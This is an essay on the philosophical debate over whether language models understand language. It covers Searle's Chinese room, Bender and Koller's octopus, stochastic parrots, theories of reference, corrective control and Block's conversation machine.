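Searle wrote that computer programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they have rules for arranging symbols but the symbols aren't about anything. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright argues that this may have been true of programs in 1980 but isn't true of language models. He imagines a chart that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are. The rattlesnake, at (8, 3), is closer to the scorpion, at (5, 2), than to the tiger, at (10, 10). A language model does something similar with words in thousands of dimensions, so that "shoe" is near "boot" and far from "tree". The model had to develop this map itself during training, whereas the man in Searle's Chinese room was given a book of correct answers.

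Chang-Eop Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* makes a more cautious version of this argument. Kim thinks the Chinese room, unlike some thought experiments, loses force when the technology changes. The choice between one death and five is just as hard if a self-driving car replaces the runaway trolley, but the Chinese room relies on two features of the programs of 1980. People wrote their rules in advance, for separate symbols with no built-in similarities, and the programs had no access to what they were processing, just as the man in the room can't tell a question about emotions from one about geography.

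Language models differ on both points, according to Kim. Models trained separately on text and on images tend to arrange concepts in similar ways as they improve, probably because both kinds of data reflect the same world. Much of the overall similarity disappears after a correction for network size, but concepts that are neighbours in one model still tend to be neighbours in another. There is also evidence that some of what models report about their internal states depends on those states, though Claude's account of how it adds shows that such reports can be wrong. Kim doesn't conclude that models understand. He separates understanding into capturing the structure of the world, having access to one's own states, and felt experience. The man in the room has plenty of felt experience, but when it comes to Chinese he has almost none of the structure or the access.

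Searle could answer that, as he had already said, his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program. If the man had a model's weights instead of a rule book, he could calculate the vector for "tiger" and its distance from every other vector without knowing that any of them had to do with animals. So Wright's map refutes the argument only if having and using such a map is enough for understanding, which Searle denies.

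The map does weaken another of Searle's claims, that any meaning a program seems to have is only in the minds of its programmers and users. That was plausible for the programs of Schank's group, who had to write down what happens in restaurants, but nobody wrote down the steps Claude uses to get from "Dallas" to "Austin".

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, however much training data it has. Form is the observable side of language, such as sounds or marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. On their account, understanding an expression means working out that intention, which concerns something outside language.

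In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages by an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that response. She finds the reply meaningful, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then an angry bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is.

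Searle assumes that the man in the room answers perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the question about the bear on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses, because people always have new things to say. But a system can produce an answer it hasn't memorised, as Claude Opus 4.5's direct answers to Greenblatt's random expressions show.

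These successes don't quite refute Bender and Koller, because their claim covers only systems that learn solely by predicting text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from labelled examples, photographs, or tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs. Chat models also learn from human ratings and from problems with checkable answers, and many learn from images. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* treats the story as an illustration, not a diagnostic test. If that is right, even a perfect reply about the bear would not refute Bender and Koller's claim.

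Later findings are relevant to a stricter example from Bender and Koller. A model learns from English text and separately from a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They think this is impossible because neither collection shows which words go with which things. But if text and images lead to similar arrangements of concepts, a system might be able to match the two by comparing those arrangements, as someone could match two maps of the same coastline when only one has place names. The similarities Kim describes are partial, though, and it's unclear whether they would be enough for counting the jumping dogs.

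### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021), a paper largely about the social harms of large models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has seen, according to how likely they are to occur together and without reference to meaning.

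It also explains why the result seems meaningful. Readers automatically form an idea of who wrote a text and what that person meant, and they do the same with a model's text, although in Bender and Gebru's view nobody meant anything by it. This is a good account of readers, and it may apply even more to reasoning models, whose pages of working give people more to interpret. But it explains only why we would see understanding even if there were none, and doesn't show that there is none.

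The paper bases this partly on Bender and Koller and partly on experiments. BERT, an early Google model, did well on a test of understanding arguments, but its accuracy fell to chance after researchers added altered versions of the test items to remove misleading clues in the wording. Such results are good evidence about the models tested, but the paper goes further and says that no model's text is grounded in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. *The Philosophy of Language Models* calls this sort of inference the redescription fallacy. A system's training objective doesn't fully describe what the system does once trained, and researchers have since found internal models of a game board and of a city's streets in trained systems.

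The paper's claim about intention is harder to dismiss. A model could have a map of Manhattan without wanting to tell anyone the way, and the evidence that models have stable goals is inconclusive.

### Words that refer through their history

Many philosophers think words get their reference from their history of use. Someone who has heard only that Feynman was a physicist can still refer to Feynman, because other people's use of the name leads back to him. *The Philosophy of Language Models* describes how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. On their account, a model's words refer to the same things as the words in its training data if the model belongs to the community of speakers in the right way.

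The usual objection is that a speaker has to intend to use a name for the same person as others do, and it's unclear whether models can intend anything. Steffen Koch answers that models are designed to continue existing patterns of use, and that this design can take the place of the intention. Jessica Pepp argues that the intention isn't required, since mechanical repetition can also pass a name on. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to cultural technologies, whose output inherits its meaning from human writing. But they point out that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up names for its parts, and those names have no earlier use to inherit meaning from.

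These arguments work well against the claim that a model's output is meaningless, but they do little to show whether the model understands it. A photocopy of a page about Mount Everest refers to Mount Everest, but no one thinks the photocopier understands mountains. In Emma Borg's view, a model's sentences have meaning because they defer to the way people use the words, but the model lacks the original capacity to mean something.

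Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning doesn't require reference. "Perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful although no such machine exists. On their view, a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts, and a model can learn those relations from text. One difficulty is that the standard version of this theory also requires links to perception and action. Also, learning that "thunder" often appears near "lightning" in text is not the same as learning to infer one from the other.

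### Cameras, tools and correction

Many current models can process images as well as text. Wright thinks this removes whatever was left of Searle's objection. If someone points a phone at an apple and asks what it is, the model will name it and suggest desserts to make with it, so it connects the word to the thing.

Searle had already answered this by imagining the room inside a robot, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from a television camera and others operating the robot's legs. He argued that the man would still only be matching shapes, without knowing that he was seeing or walking. Bender and Koller think images could provide some of what text lacks, whereas Searle thinks a camera only supplies more symbols.

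In a more recent paper, *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) accepts that models' words may refer to things but argues that having meaningful representations is different from being able to notice and repair new mistakes about the world. For example, if a calibrated instrument reports that "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", logs, standard samples and later tests can expose an error. A model that relies only on text may write the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports of this type. The two sentences mean the same thing, but a change in the sample could affect only the instrument's.

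Reynolds says that a text-only model inherits corrections that people made before its training but cannot receive new ones. Search tools, cameras and the ability to run code can each make this possible for particular tasks. For example, a model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault is responding to something outside its own text. This counts as what Reynolds calls corrective control only if the evidence reaches the system, the check is sufficiently independent, the system can locate the error, and the revision improves the result.

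This makes the number of passes relevant again, but only in a limited way. A long chain of thought can help a model find a contradiction or an arithmetic slip, but not learn a fact that is in neither its weights nor its input. The model that invented the time in Tokyo could have reasoned for 10,000 tokens without learning it, whereas checking a clock would have been enough. Long reasoning can achieve more in mathematics than in, say, news reporting, because a mathematical problem, unusually, contains most of what a model needs to check its work.

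Reynolds's account can be tested. If it is right, comparing several of a model's own answers should help most when they might be inconsistent, searching should help most when a record is missing, and training on human preferences should improve conversation before it improves accuracy. If every addition helped equally with every task, that would count against the account. The account explains when to trust a system, but leaves open whether a system with all these sources of correction would understand anything.

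### Block's conversation machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, argues more directly than the arguments so far that good answers could come from something with no intelligence at all. A person can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

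Nobody could build this machine, because at one keystroke per second on a 30-key keyboard there are about 10^5,300 possible texts, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If it existed, it would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster" and any wit in its replies would belong to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

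Block supports his view with the example of a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each one's moves against the other, so that they are playing each other, and we can't judge his own ability from his excellent moves. Block doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked differently, and he says that if a machine could learn and solve problems by general principles, its intelligence would be its own. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he admits he can't define.

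A single forward pass is not much like this machine, because no model could store an answer to every possible prompt. *The Philosophy of Language Models* adds that models memorise some passages word for word, but they have a limited capacity to do this, and they also produce text that wasn't in their training data. Even when Claude adds numbers, memorised facts are only part of its method. A forward pass is most like the machine when it answers questions like the capital of France, which people also answer from memory.

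More passes don't automatically make a model less like Block's machine, which also works in rounds, adding each reply to the record and searching again. A longer conversation wouldn't make that machine any more intelligent. The important difference is what the table contains. Block's table holds replies that someone has already thought of for each exact conversation. A Turing machine also looks up a rule at every step, but its rules might fit on one page, and combining them can produce results that nobody has stored. A language model combines smaller steps even within one pass, and further passes let it combine many more. When a model finds a new proof, it isn't echoing anyone the way Jones echoes the grandmasters.

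### What could settle it?

The sceptics and their critics want different kinds of evidence:

| Who | What would support understanding | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Physical processes with the same causal powers as the brain's | Perfect conversation, a robot body, or a simulation of every neuron |
| Bender and Koller | Learning from data that connect words to things or to speakers' intentions | High scores that clues in the wording could explain |
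| Wright | Internal structures that work like those the brain uses to understand | Convincing replies from a rule book |
| Block | Sufficiently rich processing, perhaps with general principles of learning and problem-solving | Sensible replies to everything anyone could type |

Experiments can settle much of this, including whether a model still succeeds after researchers remove misleading clues, whether it uses an internal map, and whether access to images or tools improves its answers. They can't settle the dispute about simulated brains. Searle imagines a man who turns valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, so that correct Chinese answers come out. He thinks nothing there understands Chinese. Someone who thinks the right organisation is enough for understanding would say that the whole system does. Both agree on how the system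 works and what answers it gives, so no further measurement could decide between them.

Meaning raises a similar problem. *The Philosophy of Language Models* gives the example of a state in a frog's brain that flies cause and bees sometimes cause too. If the state stands for flies, the frog makes a mistake when it sees a bee, but if it stands for flies or bees, the frog is right both times. To choose between these descriptions, we need a theory of what the state is supposed to detect, and many philosophers look for the answer in evolution. For a language model, the corresponding history is its training, and philosophers disagree about whether learning to predict text can give an internal state the function of tracking anything outside the text. So researchers could accept every experiment on Claude's Texas features and still disagree about whether those features stand for Texas.

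Whether a model understands may be hardest to settle if understanding requires felt experience. Wright thinks we may then never find out, because we have no way of knowing whether a model experiences anything. Wright also notes that Searle's 1980 paper doesn't mention consciousness, although by 2010 Searle was describing the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness too.
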